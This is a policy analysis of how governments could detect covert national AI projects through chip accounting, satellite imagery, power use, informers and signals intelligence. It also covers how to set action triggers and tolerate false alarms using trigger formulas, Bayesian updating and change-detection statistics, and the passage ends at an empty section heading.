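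*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a national project would need a new data center with security built in from the start. Chinese satellites could photograph such a site, so the US government would find it easier to hide the site's purpose than its existence.

*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated who would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their median probability for a project led by the US government was 34 percent. The estimate comes from a small panel and concerns the future, so it is weak evidence about whether such a project exists now.

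The Pentagon has kept some AI work secret. DSIAC's *AI arms race*, a collection of items from a Defense Department information center, includes an older news report on a secret effort to predict missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. A tool this specialized probably needed far less computing than a frontier model, so it would have been much easier to hide.

### What each kind of evidence can catch

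Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how states could check a treaty on large-scale AI. Inspectors would have to confirm what declared chips are doing, and also that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside chips
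- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, although the three that rely on hardware still need substantial research. National intelligence is the only layer Baker and colleagues list as possibly feasible without the other country's cooperation. No AI treaty is in force, so Washington and Beijing have to depend on national intelligence, satellite images and public sources, the last two of which Baker and colleagues treat as less robust supplements.

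| Evidence | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Large stocks of chips without a known owner | Secret work by a known owner |
| Power | Large loads that run day and night | Sites that resemble factories or generate their own electricity |
| Satellite images | Construction, and cooling equipment for about 10 MW or more | Small sites, and the purpose of any site |
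| Suppliers | Orders, contracts and payments | Purchases through ordinary companies |
| Informers | Existence, scale and purpose | Projects known to few people, all of them loyal |
| Signals intelligence | Plans and results in intercepted messages | Unknown from public sources |

### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data in *How to Catch a GPU* to break down the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips by owner. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch's count of H100-equivalents. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

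Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This limit holds only if the known owners are not involved in the hidden project. If Alibaba or Microsoft set aside a data center for its government, Epoch would already have counted the chips among the 15.7 million. Under a treaty, inspectors could check how each owner uses its chips, but nobody can demand that today.

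### How small a site can observers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of cooling. A site of that size fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

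| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good; a state would find it difficult to hide, but might succeed |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly good, unless the state is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none from outside |

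The 10 MW boundary rests on a single public study, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a boundary, and the sample could only include data centers that somebody already knew about. Intelligence agencies may be able to find data centers below 10 MW.

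Electricity use is of limited help in finding a hidden AI project. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines run day and night, as data centers do. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. An agency would also need the utility's records, which a rival government won't hand over. A large site can also run without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

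Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on how much computing a dangerous project needs. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from several draft treaties. A 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while two others set the limit at 10^27. If chips run at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 operations in about three days but need almost eight years to reach 10^27. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the higher limit in nine to ten months.

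Searching for buildings could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27 operations, but would do little to enforce one of 10^24. This is one reason the stricter draft calls for bringing chips into monitored sites and watching any group with more computing power than 16 H100s.

Technical progress makes a hidden project harder to find. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, and newer chips fit more computing into the same building.

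Some proposed ways to evade detection avoid using a single large building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites could probably track the construction of an underwater site but that a finished one would be much harder to detect. According to the paper, such a site would be uneconomic for any purpose except concealment, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. China's known underwater AI center is off Hainan, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that it supports assistants based on DeepSeek's models.

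Developers can also divide a training run among distant data centers. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, warns that this undermines policies that rely on monitoring large sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, but it assumes that the international agreement MIRI proposes is in place.

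### Suppliers, informers and intercepted messages

Purchasing records show what an institution is trying to build, usually with a delay. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 for AI used in command, surveillance and targeting. It appeared more than a year after the last request, and it gives a good picture of the military's ordinary demand for AI but not of its most secret purchases. Even the public records take work to interpret. For example, C4ADS found that Chinese universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips through companies without credentials, as parts of much larger contracts.

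Agencies can also search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests. The paper also recommends anonymous whistleblower channels and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project. According to the paper, AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace.

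An informer can reveal a project's purpose as well as its existence. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving a foreign agency convincing evidence. If 160 people know, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

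1 − 0.999^160 ≈ 15 percent.

If 700 people know, the chance of exposure is 50 percent. A research team as large as the one behind DeepSeek's V3 would be close to the lower figure. The builders, electricians and officials who had to know the purpose would raise the chance, though travel restrictions like those China imposed in 2026 would lower it.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with noise and disinformation. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. Both could happen, and agencies would then depend more on human sources while finding them harder to run.

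Signals intelligence could reveal all three secrets at once if an agency broke into the right network. Scher and Thiergart suggest targeting AI developers, data centers and chip makers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how large a project must be for signals intelligence to find it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation, which suggests it considers their present methods inadequate.

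China may find it easier to spy on American AI projects than the United States does to spy on Chinese ones. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a study, circulated in the White House, that found all the new American data centers vulnerable. This doesn't prove that China has broken into any of them, but China might know about an American project in a commercial data center even if the public doesn't.

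### How much computing could China divert?

The most specific public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario from July 2026, Washington and Beijing agree to slow AI development. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could secretly acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent (80 percent interval) of the world's AI computing by the start of the deal.

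The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort one year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out the scenario's policies. It covers what China could acquire without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American analysts might well have strong suspicions.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the deal began then, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total.

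Neither the treaty nor the enforcement exists today, so this range isn't an estimate of what China could hide now. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3.3 percent of the world's 20.2 million and more than twice the top of the AI Futures range. Those chips went to many buyers rather than to one covert project, but smuggling on this scale shows that present enforcement falls far short of what the supplement assumes.

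China also does not need to smuggle chips for a secret project, because no agreement restricts how it uses the chips it has. If the government quietly reserved a tenth of the country's 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a project would have 150,000 to 280,000, or 10 to 19 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The government could spread that capacity across data centers that already appear in satellite images.

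### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Optimists about detection can argue that a hidden project would be too small to matter. The AI Futures Project expects the covert project in its scenario to advance slowly, because computing drives much of AI progress and the open projects have hundreds of times as much. This depends on how well algorithmic improvements can make up for having fewer chips. Research stays public in the scenario, so a covert team could copy every published advance. If someone discovered a much more efficient way to train models, a previously harmless cluster could become dangerous without any additional chips.

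The optimistic estimates also tend to concern outsiders who cheat on a deal that both governments support. One reader of the AI Futures announcement objected that the two governments could run covert projects themselves, with more computing and knowledge than any outsider. Each government would gain an advantage by going slightly further than the other, even if both were frightened enough to sign such a treaty. That fear might deter them from cheating, but it might only persuade them to agree on a lower limit before breaking it.

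Agencies also have to act on what they find. According to Remler, by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models were publicly released. Washington would need to handle ambiguous intelligence about a secret site much faster.

The pessimistic estimates are also limited because they come almost entirely from public research. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects, and say they have not investigated deliberate concealment thoroughly. They judge only that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", not that it would probably escape notice. To keep a site hidden for years, a state has to prevent its discovery through satellite images, suppliers, staff and foreign hackers, and a single failure would expose it.

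A covert project also can't recruit openly or buy from the cheapest supplier, and it forgoes the revenue that helps companies pay for their chips. A government with legal access to its companies' best models may decide that a separate project isn't worth building. That would make secret sites less likely but increase the chance that known sites are used secretly, which satellites can't detect.

### What silence proves

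Suppose analysts give a covert project a 10 percent chance of existing and then see no sign of it for two years. If they would detect a real project with probability *d* each year, the chance that it exists after *n* quiet years is

0.1 × (1 − *d*)^*n* / [0.1 × (1 − *d*)^*n* + 0.9].

This example starts with a 10 percent probability that a secret project exists and assumes that two years pass without detection. If a real project had a 50 percent chance of being detected each year, it would stay hidden for two years a quarter of the time, and the probability that one exists would fall to 0.025 / 0.925, or about 2.7 percent. If the chance of detection were 15 percent per year, a real project would stay hidden 72 percent of the time, and the probability would fall to 7.4 percent.

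| Chance of detection per year | After 1 quiet year | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.5% |

Analysts need four years without evidence of a project to bring the probability below 1 percent at the higher rate, and 15 years at the lower rate, which is far too long to be useful in a field that changes within months.

The historical record fits the lower rate better. Governments took about seven years on average to confirm the eight secret programs discussed earlier, which is the average that a constant 14 percent chance of confirmation per year would produce. The true rate may be lower, since the record leaves out programs that nobody found. But some analysts usually suspected a program years before it was confirmed, so a lack of even rumors should be somewhat stronger evidence against a hidden program than a lack of proof.

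The formula also assumes that the chance of finding a covert project is the same every year, which may be wrong. Suppose half of all possible covert projects have a flaw that exposes them within a year, and the other half are hidden so well that nobody ever finds them. A first year without a detection lowers the probability that a project exists from 10 to 5.3 percent. The probability then stays at 5.3 percent no matter how many more years pass without a detection, because only the well-hidden projects remain.

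Analysts should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of project. They might have a 50 percent chance per year of finding a new secret site with a million H100-equivalents, but a much smaller chance of learning that a ministry is using part of a known site. Finding nothing for two years would then be fairly good evidence that no such secret site exists, but almost no evidence against a ministry project.

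A lack of news reports is weaker evidence against a secret project than an intelligence agency finding nothing, because an agency may not disclose what it finds. The US government waited about a year to publish its evidence of Syria's reactor. Anyone who relies on newspapers has to multiply the chance that an agency finds the project by the chance that the news gets out. If both are 50 percent a year, a newspaper reader has a 25 percent chance each year of learning about a project that exists. Two years without news would then lower a 10 percent suspicion that there is one to 5.9 percent.

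## How early must a trigger be set when the signs arrive late?

A government that gets late news of a rival's progress can compensate by acting when the rival reaches a lower level of capability than the one it fears. How much lower depends on how fast the rival is improving, how late the news arrives and how long the response takes. At the growth rates METR measured in 2026, the right trigger can be so low that the rival has already passed it.

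### The trigger formula

A rival that reaches some level *T* today keeps improving while the news travels and while the government prepares its response. Let *d* be the doubling time, *L* the observation lag and *R* the response time. When the policy takes effect, the rival's level is *T* × 2^((*L* + *R*)/*d*). The policy arrives just in time if this equals *H*, the level the government wants to forestall, so the trigger is

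*T* = *H* / 2^((*L* + *R*)/*d*).

Suppose a government wants a policy in force before a rival's model reaches a task horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. As illustrative values, let *L* be 8 months and *R* 12 months. The 8 months would cover five months in which the developer withholds the model, one month of testing, and two months before senior officials accept the result. The shortest of the table's three doubling times, 89 days, is METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024.

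| Doubling time | Growth in 20 months | Trigger | Rival's actual horizon when the report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7-fold | 22 hours | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 32-fold | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 115-fold | 1.4 hours | 9 hours |

The 22-hour trigger is above the 16-hour limit of METR's reliable measurements, so a planner who expects the slow rate would be waiting for a value the standard test can't confirm.

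A planner who already has a report can turn the formula around to find the longest response that would still be in time. If the report gives a horizon of *M* hours, that response time is

*R* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*M*) − *L*.

If a report puts the rival at 16 hours, the government has about 15 months to respond before the rival passes 160 hours if the doubling time is 7 months, 5 months if it is 4 months, and less than 2 months if it is 89 days. A negative result means that the rival had probably passed 160 hours before the report arrived.

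### When the inputs are wrong

Overestimating the doubling time makes the policy late. Suppose the planner assumes 7 months and sets the trigger at 22 hours, but the true figure is 4 months. The rival then goes from 22 to 160 hours in a little over 11 months. The report takes eight of those months to arrive, and the policy takes effect almost nine months too late. If the planner instead assumes 4 months when the true figure is 7, and sets the trigger at 5 hours, the policy takes effect 15 months before the rival reaches 160 hours.

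The observation lag matters less than the doubling time, but it still matters a good deal. At a doubling time of 4 months, the trigger is 10 hours if the lag is 4 months and 2.5 hours if the lag is 12 months. Because both inputs are uncertain, the trigger could be anywhere from half an hour to 33 hours. A government that wrote a fixed number of hours into a law or treaty would probably have to amend that number within a year, so it would do better to adopt the formula and update the inputs.

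Planners can avoid some of this by using a measure that grows more steadily. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by a roughly constant number of points a year, so the trigger is the level to forestall minus the yearly rise times (*L* + *R*)/12. Over 20 months, that puts the trigger 23 points below that level at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year and 27 points below it at OpenAI's rate of 16.4. The two triggers are only three or four months of progress apart. But planners first have to decide which index score corresponds to the danger, and a score of 175 is much harder to interpret than a month-long task.

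### Fewer false alarms, later warnings

So far, a single report has been enough to trigger the policy. Real readings fluctuate, so a planner who acts on the first high one will often be wrong. Waiting for more readings reduces false alarms but adds delay.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this problem, and it is now called CUSUM (cumulative sum). For each reading, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The logarithm is positive if the reading is more likely when a change has occurred than when it hasn't. The analyst adds these values to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold. If five readings contribute −0.4, 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and 1.4, the total goes 0, 0.9, 1.5, 1.2, 2.6. With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm comes on the fifth reading, although no single reading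 would have raised it alone.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules of this kind and proved that they are close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. Later work found that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's problem, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024). Lorden's problem is to minimize the average delay in the worst case while keeping false alarms below a set rate. His result gives an approximation:

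expected delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / information per reading.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to detecting when language models start making things up, explains why. Each reading after the change adds, on average, some amount of evidence, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). To limit false alarms to one in γ readings, the analyst has to accumulate ln γ nats before raising the alarm.

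Suppose an agency gets one reading per quarter, and each provides 0.5 nats of evidence. Normally distributed readings provide this much when the change shifts their average by one standard deviation. If the agency accepts one false alarm in ten years, or one in 40 readings, the delay is ln 40 / 0.5, or 7.4 readings, which is about 22 months. If it accepts one every two years, the delay is ln 8 / 0.5, or 4.2 readings, about 12 months.

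These figures are too pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) warns that this kind of approximation can be poor for a closely related rule unless false alarms are very rare, and one in eight is not rare. The last column below uses statistician David Siegmund's finer approximation for normally distributed readings.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay, simple formula | Delay, finer approximation |
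|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 18 months | 10 months |
| 10 years | 22 months | 13 months |
| 20 years | 26 months | 17 months |

The simple formula overstates the delay by half or more, but in both columns, cutting false alarms from one every two years to one every ten years adds between seven and ten months to the delay.

Both also rely on conditions that AI monitoring doesn't meet. The analyst has to know how readings are distributed before and after the change, and nobody has a record of dozens of comparable AI projects to learn this from. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes a partial remedy, running CUSUM with a suitable pair chosen from all the plausible distributions. The readings must also be independent, but this quarter's benchmark scores often come from the same models as last quarter's. On the other hand, the formulas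 treat the change as a single jump. A rival that keeps improving produces stronger readings every quarter, so the alarm should come sooner than the table implies.

If a hidden program produces the same readings as no program, the information per reading is zero, as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes in defining the measure. The formula then gives an infinite delay whatever the threshold.

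Time spent waiting for more readings counts as observation lag, so it lowers the trigger further. With a doubling time of 4 months, another 13 months of lag would cut the 5-hour trigger to about half an hour. A planner who insists on few false alarms may therefore have to set the trigger so low that many harmless models reach it.

*Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) considers the reverse problem, which suits this planner better. Mei fixes the acceptable delay and then looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms. If the government can accept a delay of nine months, or three readings, Siegmund's approximation gives a false alarm about every four years. Officials can then decide whether that rate is acceptable. If it isn't, they need better readings.

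Better readings shorten the delay more than accepting more false alarms does. The intelligence office described earlier reported 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of the others. If it delivered an independent judgment of that quality every quarter, each would provide about 1.4 nats of evidence. By the simple formula, the delay would then fall from 22 months to 8, with the false alarm rate held at one in ten years. Accepting five times as many false alarms with the weaker readings would only reduce the delay to 12 months.

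### How sure must a government be before it acts?

How many false alarms a government should accept depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has reached the trigger, *C*_false the cost of acting when it has not, and *C*_miss the cost of failing to act when it has. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. Acting is cheaper if

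*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

Suppose a needless tightening of export rules would cost $5 billion and a missed development would cost $45 billion. The government should act once the probability of a development exceeds 5/(5 + 45), or 10 percent, even though tightening at a probability that low will usually prove needless.

The table shows how strong the evidence has to be if the government starts from a 5 percent suspicion.

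| Cost of needless action compared with a miss | Probability at which to act | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% | 2.1 |
| Equal | 50% | 19 |
| Nine times | 90% | 171 |

One report from the intelligence office raises the suspicion to 30 percent, which would justify the export rules but not a measure with a threshold of 50 percent. Two independent reports raise it to 77 percent, which would justify that measure too. But 77 percent is still well below the threshold in the last row, which might apply to sabotaging a rival's data center because that could start a war.

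The cost of a miss should include only the harm the policy would have prevented. If the export rules would prevent half of the $45 billion loss, the threshold rises from 10 to 18 percent.

The threshold rises much more if the government can decide again next quarter. Suppose the $45 billion loss builds up evenly over three years. Waiting one quarter then costs $3.75 billion if the rival has reached the trigger, and the threshold becomes 5/8.75, or 57 percent. This is an upper limit, because a government that waits one quarter may end up waiting several. *Quickest Change Detection* gives the full solution for a change that has the same chance of beginning in each period until it begins. The best rule is still to act when the probability passes a fixed level, but the analyst has to account for possible future readings when calculating that level.

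The planner can use the same comparison between acting late and acting early to choose the doubling time in the trigger formula. If each month of lateness is nine times as bad as each month of acting early, the planner should accept a 10 percent chance of being late. Suppose the planner gives a 10 percent chance to a doubling time of 89 days, 50 percent to 4 months and 40 percent to 7 months. The 5-hour trigger is then the right choice, because it would be late only if the doubling time were 89 days.

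Officials will disagree far more about how much harm a mistake would do than about the arithmetic. An official who thinks a miss would be catastrophic can justify acting on almost any rumor by choosing a large enough number for that harm. But writing the numbers down at least lets colleagues see where they disagree.

### Signs that share a source

Several weak signs can together raise a government's suspicion above its threshold if their errors are independent. Suppose two signs each appear 80 percent of the time when a rival is preparing a very large training run and 20 percent of the time when it is not. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if they are independent, the combined ratio is 16, and seeing both raises a 5 percent suspicion to 46 percent.

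Now suppose the second analyst repeats the first analyst's conclusion half the time. Once the first sign has appeared, the second appears 90 percent of the time if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60 percent of the time if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The second sign's ratio falls to 1.5 and the combined ratio to 6, so the suspicion rises to 24 percent instead of 46.

Suppose a leak is four times as likely to appear if a suspicion is true as if it is false. Counting the leak once raises a 5 percent suspicion to 17 percent, but an analyst who counts the same leak five times will raise it to 98 percent.

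Shared sources are often hard to notice. Public estimates of chip smuggling into China were partly based on one another, and estimates of a data center's chips and power may depend on the same satellite image. Analysts can also share an assumption, as they did when they treated Soviet factory capacity as a count of missiles. Before multiplying, an analyst should group signs by origin and ask how likely each new sign would be, given those already observed.

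*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) recommends tracking several signposts, since a single signal rarely justifies changing a plan, and correcting for any correlation among them. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) evaluates signposts by relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Adding a tenth sign from a source that already supplies nine does not make a watch list more complete.

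### Two-stage triggers

Early signs such as construction seldom justify an expensive policy, but waiting for a tested model may leave too little time for one. A two-stage trigger starts preparation at the early sign and the policy at the late one. Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021) gives New Zealand planners similar guidance, under which they review their objectives at a signal and act at a trigger.

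Suppose that nine of the twelve months of response time go into drafting rules, hiring inspectors and negotiating with allies. If an early sign arrives at least nine months before the late one, the government can do this work in between and will need only three more months after the late sign. At a doubling time of 4 months and a lag of 8, the trigger for the late sign then rises from 5 hours to 24. The government can wait for much stronger evidence without finishing its response any later.

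Preparation is cheap enough to start on weak evidence. If the early sign is right one time in five, the government will prepare needlessly four times out of five. At $100 million each, four needless preparations cost $400 million. Carrying out the full $5 billion policy each of those four times would waste $20 billion.

A government might start with a 5 percent suspicion and plan to act at 50 percent. Satellite images of a very large building with heavy cooling have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the suspicion to 17 percent, so preparation begins. Months later, testers find that a model released by the same developer exceeds the trigger. If that evidence has a ratio of 20 and comes from a separate source, the suspicion rises to 81 percent and the policy starts. If instead a year passes without such a model, and its absence has a ratio of 0.3, the suspicion falls from 17 to 6 percent and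 the government should stop preparing. Unless it sets an expiry date in advance, agencies will be tempted to keep the inspectors and the budget.

The scheme fails if the early sign never comes, as when a rival trains its model in an existing data center. With no new construction to see, the government doesn't start preparing, and it still has the full twelve months of preparation to do when the test results arrive. It therefore needs a fallback trigger at 5 hours, so that a test result above that level starts preparation even if satellites have detected nothing.

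When errors are rare, a test that collects its observations in at most three batches needs about as few of them, on average, as one that decides after every observation whether to continue. Two batches are enough in a special symmetric case. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews this result, which Lorden published in 1983. It concerns a fixed question rather than a change that could begin at any time, but it suggests that an agency needn't run its most expensive collection continuously. The agency can order a large batch when a sign that is cheap to monitor appears, and a final one if the answer is still unclear.

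### What climate planners found

Planners who prepare for floods and droughts have worked for years on how to choose signs that arrive in time. Haasnoot and colleagues developed their method for the Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from flooding and water shortages. They ask whether planners can measure a sign, whether it comes early enough, how often it misleads, whether officials will believe it, and whether it connects to a decision that somebody has the authority to make. The formulas don't include the last two criteria, but DeepSeek's technical report on V3 apparently failed both, even though it was public, early and accurate.

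They also tested signs against simulated futures. In a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100, the yearly rain shortfall showed a detectable trend between about 2025 and 2035 in half of the simulations. The river's average summer flow took until about 2035 to 2045 to show one. Two reasonable signs of the same change can thus become detectable a decade apart.

In general, Haasnoot and colleagues expect averages to give earlier warning than extremes, and causes to give earlier warning than damage. Flood damage convinces officials more readily than these earlier signs, but floods are rare and many things affect how much they destroy. In AI, chip supply should likewise give earlier warning than a major cyberattack, because it is closer to the cause and the attack is the damage.

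They suggest grading signals by the statistical test's significance level, which is the chance of seeing such a trend when nothing has changed. They call a signal strong below 5 percent, moderate from 5 to 15 percent and weak from 15 to 25 percent. Weak signals are enough to begin research or preparation, while large investments usually need strong ones. But if a measure takes 20 to 30 years to build and being late would be disastrous, they would consider acting on a weak signal, particularly if projections support it.

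Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise*, designed a two-stage trigger for six places in New Zealand. It was meant to prompt action before floods that now have a 1 percent chance of happening each year began to happen five times in a decade. Such floods are too rare to give early warning, so they counted smaller ones. The early signal is five floods in a decade of the size that now has an 18 percent chance each year, and the trigger is five in a decade of the size that now has a 5 percent chance.

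| Stage | What planners count in ten years | Median start of the ten-year period |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal | Five floods of the 18% size | 2030 |
| Trigger | Five floods of the 5% size | 2043 |
| Level to forestall | Five floods of the 1% size | 2054 |

Planners may have only two of the 11 years between the trigger and the level to forestall left in which to act. If they start counting in 2043, they may not record the fifth flood until 2052.

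Stephens and colleagues had 80 percent confidence that the early signal would come before the damaging level, but only 50 percent confidence that the trigger would. They found it hard to choose a sign that would probably come in time but not decades too early. The same triggers worked badly elsewhere. In Zanzibar, where tides dominate, the three stages came close together and left little time to act. In Galveston, Texas, where storm surges dominate, they came much later and overlapped more. A trigger that Washington has tuned to Chinese companies that publish their weights may work just as badly for a company that doesn't, and Beijing will need different triggers for American companies.

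Pacific Grove, California, chose a simpler rule. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions describes a draft plan that is triggered when the sea level averages more than three inches above a set baseline for a year. Averaging over a year prevents a single storm from triggering the plan, but it also adds a year's delay.

Waiting for a year's average matters little when the sea takes decades to rise. But if a rival's horizon doubles every 4 months, it would grow eightfold before officials had that average. Climate planners also have long tidal records and models of how fast the sea will rise, and they still struggle to tell a timely signal from a premature one. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends that, before adopting a plan, planners test whether it can adapt on time. AI planners could do this by running a trigger on the public record of 2023 to 2026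 to see when it would have gone off.

### Measures that tolerate late news

A government can also choose measures that depend less on timely news. The table applies the trigger formula to responses of different lengths, again for a 160-hour horizon and a lag of 8 months.

| Response time | Trigger, 7-month doubling | Trigger, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 66 hours | 34 hours |
| 3 months | 54 hours | 24 hours |
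| 12 months | 22 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 months | 7 hours | 38 minutes |

At the faster rate, a government that needs two years to respond has to act when models reach a very ordinary level, while one that needs a month can wait until they reach a remarkable one. Even a government that could respond instantly would need a trigger of 40 hours at that rate to make up for the observation lag.

Measures that a government can undo are easier to justify on weak evidence. Suppose the needless export rules would cost $5 billion over a year, but officials could lift them after three months if the report proved wrong. The cost of a false alarm falls to $1.25 billion, and the threshold for action falls from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. A graduated plan therefore starts with the cheapest and most reversible step, such as requiring cloud companies to report large foreign customers, and moves to costlier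 ones as the evidence strengthens.

Some measures are worth taking whatever the rival is doing. Protecting laboratories against theft, repairing weak computer systems and training more people to test models all help a government even if it doesn't detect a particular Chinese or American project in time. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions makes a similar case for "no regret" strategies on the coast, which leave a community free to choose among several responses later.

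The main objection to this approach is that mild measures may not be enough. If a reporting rule prevents a tenth of the harm that a full export ban would, being able to impose it quickly is a modest advantage. Standing measures also cost money every year, even when nothing happens. At $1 billion a year, a permanent defense costs as much in five years as one needless round of the export rules in the example.

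A false alarm can also do permanent harm, even if the measure it triggers is reversible. A government can lift an export ban in a day, but by then foreign customers may have signed contracts with other suppliers, and the rival may have started building its own chip factories. If officials impose and lift the same rule several times, companies will learn to wait it out.

Gradual escalation takes time too. If a plan has four steps and officials study the results for six months between steps, the last step comes 18 months after the first. If the rival's task horizon doubles every four months, it grows 23-fold in that time. The plan should let officials skip steps when the evidence is strong enough, and they should have the last step ready before they take the first.

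## What changes when the rival knows it is being watched?

The calculations so far treated the rival's behavior as fixed. But a rival government, unlike the sea, might respond to a planner's trigger. Once it knows which sign will bring export controls or sabotage, it can hide that sign, fake it, or move its effort to something nobody measures.

### Hiding, bluffing and moving the effort

A rival that expects punishment for getting ahead has a reason to look slow. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that a state facing sabotage would rationally spread false information to understate its progress. A rival that wants to deter an attack or win support has a reason to exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein did. One country can do both at once if a company boasts to investors while a ministry hides how it uses the company's models.

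Suppose a sign appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones, and an analyst starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a project is dangerous. Once the rival learns that analysts look for this sign, half of the dangerous projects that would have shown it might conceal it. Some harmless projects might also start faking it, so that it appears in 30 percent of them.

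| How rivals react | Likelihood ratio of the sign | Suspicion after seeing it | Suspicion after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 8 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Half of the dangerous projects hide it | 4 | 17% | 3.4% |
| Harmless projects also fake it | 1.3 | 6.6% | 4.3% |

With both reactions, the sign hardly moves the analyst's suspicion in either direction.

A rival can shift its effort to work that a limit doesn't cover without deceiving anyone. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 chip to comply with American export rules. Similarly, a developer facing a limit on training operations can stop just short of it and use its remaining computing to improve the finished model.

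A government can help keep a sign reliable by not revealing what would trigger a response, but a secret trigger doesn't deter anyone. Secrecy suits a government that only wants to know when to strengthen its own defenses. A government that wants the rival to hold back has to say what it will punish, and should then expect the sign to become less reliable. Bluffing is least likely to distort signs that are expensive to fake. A sham data center, unlike a boast, would need real cooling equipment and a real substation.

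### What models of preventive war conclude

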